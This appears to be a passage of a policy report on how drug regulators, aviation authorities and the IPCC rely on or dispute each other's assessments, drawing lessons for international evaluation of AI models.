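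Results from patients in one country may not hold for patients in another. The ICH's 1998 E5 guideline separates differences in people's bodies, such as genes and weight, from differences in their surroundings, such as diet and medical practice. For example, the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin reaches roughly twice the concentration in the blood of Asian patients, so American doctors start them on a lower dose. If a regulator doubts that foreign results carry over, E5 allows it to ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new population to check that the drug behaves the same way. The company then doesn't have to repeat all its trials.

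E17, adopted in 2017, recommends planning for these differences by running one trial in several regions under a single plan. Even then, results may appear to differ between regions. A trial of ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, enrolled more than 18,000 heart patients in 43 countries. Overall, patients on ticagrelor had fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those on an older drug, but the roughly 1,400 American patients did slightly worse on it. That might have been chance, since results from a small group vary a lot, or it might have been because American doctors prescribed higher doses of aspirin alongside it. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 with a warning against taking it with high-dose aspirin.

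### How often do the FDA and the EMA agree?

Officials from the FDA and the EMA made the first joint comparison of their agencies' decisions (Kashoki et al., 2020). It covered 107 applications for new medicines that both agencies had considered between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet's commentary for lawyers, the agencies agreed on 91% of their first decisions and on 98% once companies had resubmitted or asked for a re-examination. Their final decisions differed on only two drugs, the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, both of which the EMA had approved.

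These figures are weaker evidence of shared judgment than they seem, because regulators approve most applications. If two agencies each approved 90% of applications at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The reasons the two agencies gave are stronger evidence. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that both tended to raise the same scientific problems with the same application. When the FDA approved a drug only on the second attempt, the company had usually sent the FDA extra data that the EMA had already seen.

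According to EMA, when the agencies made different decisions, the most common reason was that they had reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had received different data, often because the company applied in Europe later, when its trials had run for longer.

Agreement also falls when the question is more precise. Kühler, Bujar and colleagues (2019), in *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances*, looked at drugs from the same years that companies had submitted to both agencies within 91 days of each other, so the evidence was probably the same. Companies had proposed the same use to both agencies for 33 of these drugs, and the agencies approved the same use for 24 of them (73%). Both approved the other nine, but for different groups of patients.

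The agencies agree even less often at an earlier stage, when they have less evidence. Both run schemes that give promising drugs extra help during development. *Considering Global Development* compared 176 requests that companies made to both schemes and found that the agencies gave the same answer in 112 cases, or 64%. The agencies turned down about as many requests as they accepted, so guessing would have produced agreement on about half. The paper also checked the agencies' internal records for 58 of the disagreements and found that the company had sent them different data in only seven. Some of the rest came from differences in the schemes' rules or in what other treatments were available. The 64% figure is probably a better guide than the 91% to what would happen if two governments judged an AI model on a few weeks of tests.

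Counts of approvals can also overstate how often regulators disagree. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that between 2013 and 2023 both agencies approved 347 new drugs, while the FDA alone approved 185 and the EMA alone approved 42. But when Kühler and colleagues examined 33 drugs that only one agency had approved, they found that none of the gaps was due to a rejection. Often the company had not applied to the other agency.

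Two regulators can also approve a drug based on the same trial but interpret it differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved first, through a fast route for drugs with early evidence. The EMA later approved 28 of them and Japan 15. Where they used the same trials as the FDA, they accepted the same main measure of benefit. But the EMA often waited for newer results, typically about four and a half months more recent, and Japan often based its decision on a separate analysis for its own population. Japan approved 14 of its 15 drugs through the standard route.

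### Lecanemab: one trial, different verdicts

Lecanemab is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In its main trial, 1,795 patients received either the drug or a placebo every two weeks for 18 months. Doctors scored each patient's memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, where higher scores are worse. Patients on the placebo worsened by 1.66 points on average and those on lecanemab by 1.21.

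The difference is 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which *Advancements in Pharmacological Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* gives as a 27% slower decline. Both numbers are correct, but 27% sounds like a useful drug and 0.45 points sounds like something a family might not notice. That benefit has to be weighed against swelling in the brain, which 12.6% of treated patients had. Most had no symptoms, but a few cases of this side effect have been fatal. The risk is highest for people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4.

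The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023. A year later, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it, judging that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects. Britain approved it the next month, and Australia initially refused it that October, as *Safety and effectiveness of the anti‐amyloid monoclonal antibody (mAb) drug lecanemab* reports.

The company asked the EMA to reconsider and sent further data. In November 2024 the committee changed its recommendation to approval, but only for patients with no more than one copy of ApoE4. In that group, the rate of brain swelling was 8.9%. Britain also excludes patients with two copies. The United States and Japan do not, though their labels carry a prominent warning and advise doctors to test for the gene first, according to *Regulatory, clinical, and post-marketing challenges of lecanemab for Alzheimer's disease*.

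The regulators mostly disagreed about how much risk of brain swelling was acceptable in return for a small slowing of the disease, and for which patients, so a more accurate measurement would not have settled it. Because Europe did its own review, patients there waited until April 2025 for a drug that Americans already had. *Attitudes of specialist memory-clinic patients with early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease towards lecanemab* describes how scientists, medical societies and patient groups criticised the first refusal or found it hard to understand. But the separate review also led to a narrower approval that excludes the patients the drug is most likely to harm.

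The FDA and the EMA split in a different way over an earlier Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. The company stopped both main trials early because interim results suggested they would fail, but a later analysis of all the data found a benefit in one of them. In 2021 the FDA approved the drug on the grounds that removing amyloid was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", as *Considering challenges for the new Alzheimer's drugs* quotes it. The EMA refused it. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the approval. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

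Here the agencies disagreed about what counts as evidence. The FDA was willing to accept a change in the brain as a sign that the drug would help patients. Governments could have a similar dispute over AI. One might accept a high score on short programming tasks as a sign that a model can automate AI research, while another might insist on seeing the model complete a whole research project.

Researchers outside the regulators can reach yet another answer from overlapping trials. A Cochrane review that pooled the results of many studies of amyloid antibodies reported little or no difference for patients. The regulators judged one drug at a time, but *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* explains that the review judged the whole class together, and that four of the seven drugs with data had never been approved anywhere.

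### Relying on another country's inspectors

Regulators have gone furthest in sharing inspections of drug factories. The 1997 agreement between the United States and the EU covered these inspections, but that part never came fully into use, and the part on electrical safety stalled too. In 2017, after several years of checking each other, the two sides replaced the drug factory part with a new arrangement.

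Each EU country has its own inspectorate, and the FDA insisted on judging each one separately. From 2014, FDA staff observed European auditors examining inspectorates. For each country, the FDA also read the relevant laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and samples of past inspection reports. European auditors assessed the FDA in return, and the European Commission accepted it as equivalent in June 2017. The FDA recognised the first eight countries that November and the last of the 28 in July 2019.

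An FDA official who wants to know whether a factory in Spain is clean can now usually read the Spanish inspectors' report instead of flying there. Both sides kept the right to do their own inspections, and they excluded some products, including human blood and tissues. The arrangement covers the state of the factory, so neither side has to accept the other's opinion of the medicine made there.

Cooperation has been less consistent in a wider programme, in which regulators from several regions inspect makers of active ingredients. They readily share inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in sharing reports, and the number of joint inspections has halved, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*. Meanwhile, the FDA is making more surprise inspections of its own at factories in China and India, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign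 inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

Many smaller regulators do not have the staff to review every new drug in full. The World Health Organization (WHO) published good reliance practices for them in 2021. A regulator may use another authority's assessment as long as it confirms that the product is the same, tells the public what it relied on, and takes responsibility for the decision. It also needs enough expertise to understand the assessment and notice when local conditions differ. For example, a vaccine that needs a freezer may suit Switzerland better than a country with frequent power cuts.

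A regulator also has to choose which other regulators to rely on. WHO used to have a category of "stringent" authorities, defined largely by ICH membership. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* describes how this definition stopped working once the ICH began to admit more countries. WHO now uses a list of authorities whose performance it has assessed itself. Assessing them is slower, but membership of a standards body was never very good evidence that a regulator did its job well.

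Britain, which left the EMA's system with Brexit, has used the International Recognition Procedure since January 2024. A company that already has approval from a trusted regulator in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States can send the British regulator that approval and the foreign assessment reports. The British regulator then aims to decide within 60 days if the approval is recent and the case is simple, or within 110 days otherwise. It can still refuse, so the procedure is reliance rather than mutual recognition. None of the other regulators has to accept a British approval in return.

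### Do drug companies write their own rules?

In 2020, six of the ICH's 17 members were industry associations, and members can propose topics and help draft the guidelines. People outside the ICH may comment at step 3, but they usually do so through an industry association, according to ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines*. Companies want cheaper, quicker trials, and sometimes they get them. In the 1990s, the ICH set the length of long-term toxicity studies in rats at six months, though some regulators had asked for twelve. This saved time and animals, but a shorter study is less likely to catch a harm that develops slowly.

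The ICH answers concerns about industry influence by pointing out that only regulators can adopt a guideline. Companies also know things regulators need to know, such as whether a proposed test is practical. For E6(R3), the EMA held a workshop with patients and health professionals in 2020, three years before the draft came out. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that industry controls the result, but a weaker one against the charge that it shapes the agenda, because companies have already influenced the topic and first draft of the text that regulators vote on at step 4.

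Poorer countries have had a different complaint, that they received the rules without helping to write them. Until 2015 the only regulators in the ICH came from Canada, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, according to Citeline's *ICH Reformed At Last, Expects More Drug Regulators To Join In*. That October the ICH became an association under Swiss law and invited other regulators to join. Brazil, China, South Korea and others did, and Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025.

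To qualify for ICH membership, a regulator must apply at least three ICH guidelines, covering stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice (E6), according to SBE News (2025). Nigeria therefore had to adopt E6 before it could vote on how to change it. The condition protects the standard, since a new member that ignored the existing guidelines could otherwise block new ones. But the countries that founded ICH in 1990 never had to meet it, and they chose most of the rules that later members had to accept.

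### Why believe data from the company that profits?

A drug company may gain billions from a successful trial, yet regulators on several continents use its data. They do so partly because the company has to commit to a trial plan, or protocol, before it sees the results. The protocol states which patients will take part, what the doctors will measure and how the statisticians will analyse it. Otherwise the company could measure 20 things and report whichever looked best. If each independently had a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The late analysis of aducanumab convinced few people for the same reason. The equivalent in an AI test would be to fix the tasks, tools, computing budget and passing score before running the model.

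Making a false statement to the American government is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, and the FDA can bar offenders from working for drug companies. In 2004 a court sentenced an Alabama doctor to 57 months in prison for fraud in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, to which she had contributed about 400 patients.

Penalties for falsifying data only work if someone can detect the falsification. E6 requires hospitals and companies to keep the original records and show them to inspectors, who can compare a figure in the application with the patient's file. In 2014 French inspectors did this at GVK Biosciences, a company in Hyderabad that ran trials for makers of generic drugs, and found that staff had been falsifying heart tracings for at least five years. Although the tracings were not needed to show that the drugs worked, the EMA no longer trusted the rest of the site's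 data, and in 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 products across Europe unless their makers could supply evidence from elsewhere.

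## When does one aviation authority accept another's certificate?

Aviation authorities often accept a foreign authority's conclusion, whereas drug regulators usually read the trial data themselves even when a foreign regulator has already approved the drug. For many changes to an American aircraft, the European authority accepts the American approval without looking at the evidence, and the American authority does the same for European aircraft.

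An airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate approves a design, such as the Airbus A320. A certificate of airworthiness covers an individual aircraft and comes from the country that registers it.

### What the Chicago Convention leaves out

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Article 33 obliges each member to recognise certificates of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the treaty. Without this rule, a Kenyan airliner might need a British inspection before it could land in London. South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for ICAO's 2022 assembly, quotes the rule in full.

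Article 33 does not oblige a country to accept a foreign type certificate. If an American airline buys a jet designed in France and registers it in the United States, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design before it can issue a certificate of airworthiness. A French airline could fly an identical jet to New York without that approval.

ICAO's minimum standards are also too general to settle whether a design is safe enough. They state broad aims, while the American and European codes contain hundreds of detailed rules. Authorities therefore rely on bilateral agreements. Two authorities study each other's rules and staff, then agree how much of each other's work they can avoid repeating.

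The agreement between the United States and the European Union took effect in 2011. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how it works in practice in *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7 took effect in November 2023. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists one amendment to that revision, from June 2025, which changed the paperwork for exported parts.

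### One design crosses the Atlantic

Suppose an American company designs a new business jet and wants to sell it in Europe. The FAA first decides which rules the design has to meet. The company then tests the jet against them, for example by bending the wings, stalling the aircraft and shutting down an engine in flight. FAA staff, or company employees authorised by the FAA, check the results. If the design meets every rule, the FAA issues a type certificate.

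The company also applies for validation, the process by which EASA accepts a design that the FAA has certified. The FAA forwards the application with a list of the jet's unusual features and any exemptions from the rules. The company can apply during or after the FAA's certification work. Applying early lets EASA point out its own requirements before design changes become expensive.

The FAA then classifies the project as basic or non-basic. A new type of aircraft is always non-basic. A later change to the jet is non-basic if, for example, it involves technology new to EASA, a familiar technology in an unfamiliar role, a new exemption, or a subject on EASA's published list of safety concerns. If EASA thinks the FAA has classified a project wrongly, it can mark the case for later review but must follow the FAA's classification in the meantime.

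| Route | When it applies | What EASA does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Basic changes that leave the certificate as it is | Nothing, since the FAA's approval counts in Europe |
| Streamlined validation | Basic projects that need a new or amended certificate | Issues the certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical review |
| Technical validation | New aircraft types and other non-basic projects | Reviews selected subjects, then issues its own certificate |

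Even a technical validation covers only part of the aircraft. EASA writes a work plan, which it should limit to the subjects that made the project non-basic. The FAA checks everything else against the European rules on EASA's behalf. EASA's engineers need a reason and a manager's approval before they review a test report. EASA's pilots usually fly a new type to learn how it handles and to look for late problems, but they are not supposed to repeat the FAA's tests. The FAA then states in writing that the aircraft meets the European rules, and EASA issues its own certificate.

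American officials are therefore applying European rules. Laboratories had to do the same under the 1997 agreement on electrical equipment, which stalled. This approach works better for aircraft because the American and European codes are so similar. Many rules have the same numbers, so engineers can concentrate on a short list of differences. If the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote it decides.

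Each authority checks samples of the other's approvals afterwards. These audits can lead to changes in the procedures, but the FAA and EASA agreed not to use them to question an existing certificate unless an audit reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

After the sale, the FAA still has to track defects and accidents, and tell EASA about any unsafe condition and how to correct it. If a problem is serious, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require an inspection, a repair or a grounding. EASA normally follows with a similar directive. It can also issue one when the FAA sees no danger, but it must consult the FAA first.

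### How an authority earns recognition

These procedures make sense only if both authorities are competent. ICAO audits its members' safety oversight and publishes scores, a model that some researchers have proposed for certifying countries' oversight of AI. But an ICAO audit covers a country's whole aviation system, and a good score does not show that the country's engineers can judge a new airliner. The FAA looks more closely before it signs an agreement on aircraft design and considers only countries that already make aircraft, according to *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts* by ARSA, an American trade association for repair companies.

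An aviation authority can examine another through shadow certification, in which its experienced officials follow a real project and compare the local inspectors' judgements with their own. The FAA did this in China with the ARJ21, a regional jet from the state-owned manufacturer COMAC. The Chinese authority certified the jet in December 2014, but the exercise did not lead to an American certificate.

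In 2017 the American and Chinese authorities signed procedures for using each other's approvals, but these did not make a Chinese certificate for a large airliner automatically valid in the United States. China certified a bigger jet, the C919, in 2022, and it began carrying passengers the next year, still without American or European approval. The FAA and EASA had certified its engine in 2016, but that didn't show that the complete aircraft was safe, because the engine still has to work with the wings, software and controls.

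EASA has been conducting its own review of the C919. In April 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said the review would take another three to six years. The delay benefits Airbus and Boeing, so Chinese officials have some reason to suspect protectionism. But a cautious authority would also move slowly on the first large airliner from a manufacturer and regulator with little experience of such aircraft. Other governments do not have to wait for Europe. Indonesia's regulator accepted the ARJ21, and an Indonesian airline began flying it in 2023.

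### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX updates a 1960s design. Its engines are larger and sit further forward than the old ones, which tends to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

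Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake in normal flight, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, so it rated the failure as "major". Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing's assumption reduced the required reliability by a factor of 10,000. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure.

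Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. American law allows this delegation, and Europe has its own version. Delegation saves the government from hiring specialists in every part of an aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the design best. But the company that wants the certificate pays those engineers. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated organisation.

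The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. EASA left the review of MCAS to the FAA because nobody had presented it as critical to safety. A validating authority concentrates on what the first authority marks as new or unusual, so it will probably miss anything the first overlooks. An AI institute that examined only what a foreign institute had marked as worrying would have the same weakness.

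In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The public did not learn of the estimate until December 2019, when a congressional committee released it.

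### Grounding it and letting it back

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, noting that two new aircraft of this type had crashed shortly after take-off. The FAA told other authorities that day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy, and on 12 March it said it had found no basis for grounding it. EASA grounded the MAX that evening. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths, and the FAA grounded it too a few hours later.

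| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Approved its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The authorities that grounded the plane first had little evidence, and the FAA was right that nobody had yet proved the two crashes had a common cause. But an unnecessary grounding would have cost airlines money for a few weeks, while a third crash could have killed another 150 people.

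In April 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The review included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, the EU and Indonesia. Its report that October found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete system and had failed to keep some certification documents up to date. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough.

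The review concluded that delegation need not compromise safety if the government stays properly involved. In this case, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were checking its work for the FAA.

Meanwhile, EASA had set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again:

- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating this to the FAA
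- it would carry out a wider independent review of the design
- investigators had to understand both accidents well enough
- pilots had to receive adequate training.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilot. EASA's pilots tested the modified aircraft in flights from Vancouver in September 2020.

EASA approved the MAX's return to service ten weeks after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. Pilots in Europe may cut the power to the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the controls, if it goes off by mistake and distracts them. EASA also temporarily banned one kind of high-precision landing approach, and Boeing agreed to develop a third source of sensor data. Canada also let pilots silence a false warning, but the FAA did not. All three regulators thought the modified aircraft could fly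 safely, but they disagreed about how best to help a pilot in an emergency.

China also wanted clear conclusions from the accident investigations, and it approved the MAX more than a year after the United States did. Relations between the two countries were poor throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to technical concerns.

### What changed in validation

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA much more about systems like MCAS. The law also limits what the FAA can delegate before the agency has reviewed a company's main safety assumptions.

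Foreign authorities became harder to satisfy too. European regulators held back their endorsement of some American decisions and pressed for further design changes (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026, *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*). John Gradek, an aviation management lecturer at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX and now wanted to go through American designs "like a fine-tooth comb".

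The written procedures changed less than this suggests. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* explains that Revision 6, from March 2018, put every design change on a common set of routes, with automatic acceptance for many of them. Revision 7 came out after the crashes, but it still has the FAA classify its own projects and keeps EASA out of the technical review of basic ones. It allows EASA to examine features more closely if they resemble those involved in an earlier accident. To catch a new kind of mistake, EASA still depends heavily on the FAA noticing that something is unusual.

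### Canada, Gulfstream and the trade war

By January 2026, four American business jets, the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800, had FAA certificates but no Canadian ones. The FAA had approved the first in 2018 and the last in 2025. Gradek told The Canadian Press that Transport Canada was worried about fuel freezing in very cold conditions. According to Gradek, the FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream certify the jets first and deal with the icing problem later. Transport Canada was reluctant to grant a similar exemption. It had also lost experienced staff, which slowed its reviews.

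On 29 January President Trump announced that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. Bombardier is Gulfstream's main rival. The American register included 5,425 aircraft made in Canada, and big American airlines rely on Canadian-made planes for many regional flights.

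Shepardson and Lampert reported that the FAA did not appear to have the power to withdraw a certificate for economic reasons. Airline officials warned that if the FAA could do this, other countries would gain a powerful weapon. *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (Price and Gillies, 2026) reports that Gradek called the move unprecedented. Nobody had found anything wrong with the Canadian aircraft, and the FAA had approved Bombardier's newest jet the month before.

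Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said on 3 February that he did not interfere in certification (Bloomberg, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). Transport Canada certified the Gulfstream G500 and G600 on 15 February (CP24, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*, 2026) and the G700 and G800 by 24 February (Lampert and Shepardson, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*, 2026). The FAA never withdrew the Canadian certificates.

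MacKinnon denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals, while Gradek said that Canada's position changed after the threat. The timing strongly suggests that the threat had some effect, because Canada issued all four approvals that month, one of them more than seven years after the FAA's. But the threat may have made Canada finish its reviews sooner without making it lower its standards. EASA had already certified the G800 in April 2025, so Canada was not alone in accepting that design.

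The timing still made the Canadian certificates somewhat less useful as evidence. Before the tariff threat, a Canadian approval was good evidence that a second group of engineers had examined the aircraft and was satisfied. Now an airline cannot easily tell whether engineers resolved the icing question or the government wanted to avoid a tariff. A government that expects trade penalties for an unwelcome finding about an AI model could come under the same suspicion.

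The dispute returned when trade talks collapsed in August. Trump claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream's jets for ten years, and in September he threatened to stop Bombardier's sales in the United States. *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026) reports that he dropped that threat in October because Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas. Kansas politicians, including a Republican senator in a difficult election campaign, had lobbied the White House.

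### Why recognition has lasted

Mutual recognition has survived both the MAX crashes and the trade war. Similar codes help because authorities that disagree can usually identify the rule or test in dispute. The FAA, EASA, Canada and Brazil also have a joint management team that tries to resolve such differences for all four.

Every design also has one authority responsible for its continuing safety, normally in the country where the company designed it. An airline regulator in Kenya that finds a cracked part on an American aircraft knows that it should tell the FAA and that the FAA has to investigate. If a company sells a design to a foreign buyer, the two countries' authorities arrange a formal handover, and the old authority remains responsible until the new one takes over.

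Accident investigations check an aircraft's certification independently of the authority that issued the certificate. Under ICAO's rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. After its 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to investigators in France, not the United States. American investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report covered too little of the crew's actions, and they disagreed about why the sensor had failed. But both sides had the same recordings and accepted that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. A mistaken finding that an AI model cannot automate AI research might produce no comparable evidence until much later.

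Finally, authorities accept each other's certificates more readily because they can reopen a question without leaving the agreement. EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX against the FAA's advice and then insisted on approving the repairs itself. The agreement stayed in force, and EASA kept recognising American approvals for other aircraft.

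## How do governments agree on an IPCC assessment, and do the AI versions work the same way?

An aviation authority that doubts a foreign certificate can have its own pilot test the aircraft. The IPCC has no equivalent check, because it only assesses research that others have published. Its authors judge how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Its scientists work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Each group writes a report that can run to more than 2,000 pages, with a much shorter summary for policymakers. A synthesis report then combines the three reports.

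### From outline to final draft

Scientists propose an outline for each assessment, and governments approve it before the writing starts. For the Sixth Assessment, they approved it in September 2017. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses among them. The IPCC does not pay the authors. For the Sixth Assessment, the Bureau picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees, trying to balance expertise, region and gender.

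Working Group I had 234 scientists from 66 countries. Of these, 198 wrote the report and 36 were review editors, who supervise the handling of criticism. The report cited more than 14,000 publications.

Outside experts comment on the first draft, and anyone with relevant expertise can register to do so. Experts and governments both comment on the second draft, and governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. Working Group I received 78,007 comments in all, or nearly 400 per author. Authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). A scientist who thinks the authors ignored an objection can look up their answer.

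All this takes time. Working Group I published its report in August 2021, almost four years after governments approved the outline.

### What governments can change

At the end of an assessment, government delegates and authors meet to go through the summary. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out three levels of endorsement. "Approval" applies to the summary for policymakers and means that delegates have discussed and agreed on every line. "Adoption" applies to the longer part of the synthesis report and works section by section. "Acceptance" applies to the full working group reports and means that governments consider a report comprehensive and balanced but have not debated every line.

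During approval, a delegate can ask the authors to reword, move, qualify or delete a sentence. The authors decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, and Live Science notes that they can veto text they consider inaccurate. That veto should keep governments from adding false sentences to the summary. But every line also needs the agreement of the governments in the room, so a government can keep a true sentence out.

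The IPCC's rules allow a government that still disagrees to have its view recorded while the text goes ahead. But chairs try hard to avoid this, so a determined delegation can get the wording softened considerably in return for its consent.

### How likely is "likely"?

Scientists and officials may agree on a sentence and still understand it differently. The word "likely" might mean a 55% chance to one reader and 95% to another. The IPCC therefore gives such words fixed meanings:

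| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, describes the authors' confidence in a finding. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well different studies agree. Authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high. The 2021 report warned that the sea could rise by nearly 2 metres by 2100 if emissions stay very high. The authors had low confidence in that figure because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse, but they included it because they could not rule it out.

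Readers do not always interpret the scale as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and found that many took "very likely" to mean a chance well below 90%, even when they had the definitions. Printing the number beside the word helped.

Fixed terms also let readers follow a finding over time. The best-known example is the IPCC's statement about human influence:

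| Report | What the authors concluded | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | Likely |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely |
| 2013 | Human influence was the main cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal" |

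The evidence did grow stronger over these 20 years. The world kept warming, and researchers got better at comparing the observed pattern to climate model results with and without human emissions. Models that include only natural causes, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, do not reproduce the warming.

The last row, however, is not directly comparable with the rows above it. "Unequivocal" is not on the probability scale, and the 2021 statement is easier to prove because it says only that humans have warmed the planet, not that they were the main cause. The 2021 report separately estimated that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming since the late 19th century, compared with an observed total of 1.06°C, so human activity accounts for essentially all of it.

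### The Himalayan glacier error

In its 2007 report, Working Group II stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if they kept shrinking at the current rate. This was physically implausible, because some of the ice is hundreds of metres thick. The working group had taken the claim from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. An earlier scientific paper had given 2350 for a related projection, so somebody may have swapped two digits.

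Reviewers had questioned the passage. The Japanese government, for instance, asked how certain the authors were. The authors left the date in, and the review editors did not make them check it. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they accept the full report as a whole. The false date was in the full report and not in the summary, so line-by-line approval could not have caught it. The term "very likely" also made a guess from a magazine look like a calculated probability.

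The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but the rules had not kept up with the size of the job. It wanted review editors to use their authority, and authors to treat material from outside scientific journals more carefully. It also found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence or were too vague to be proved wrong.

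Within about a year, the IPCC had issued new guidance on uncertainty, a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also limited its leaders to one term in the same post and created an executive committee to run the organization between meetings. It did not follow the council's advice to put outsiders on that committee.

### Does approval weaken the science?

Journalists have reported governments keeping inconvenient material out of IPCC summaries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes the approval of the latest synthesis report, in 2023. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the sentence was left out. In 2014, delegates removed charts from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the charts might have affected negotiations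 over who should cut the most, but the charts stayed in the full report.

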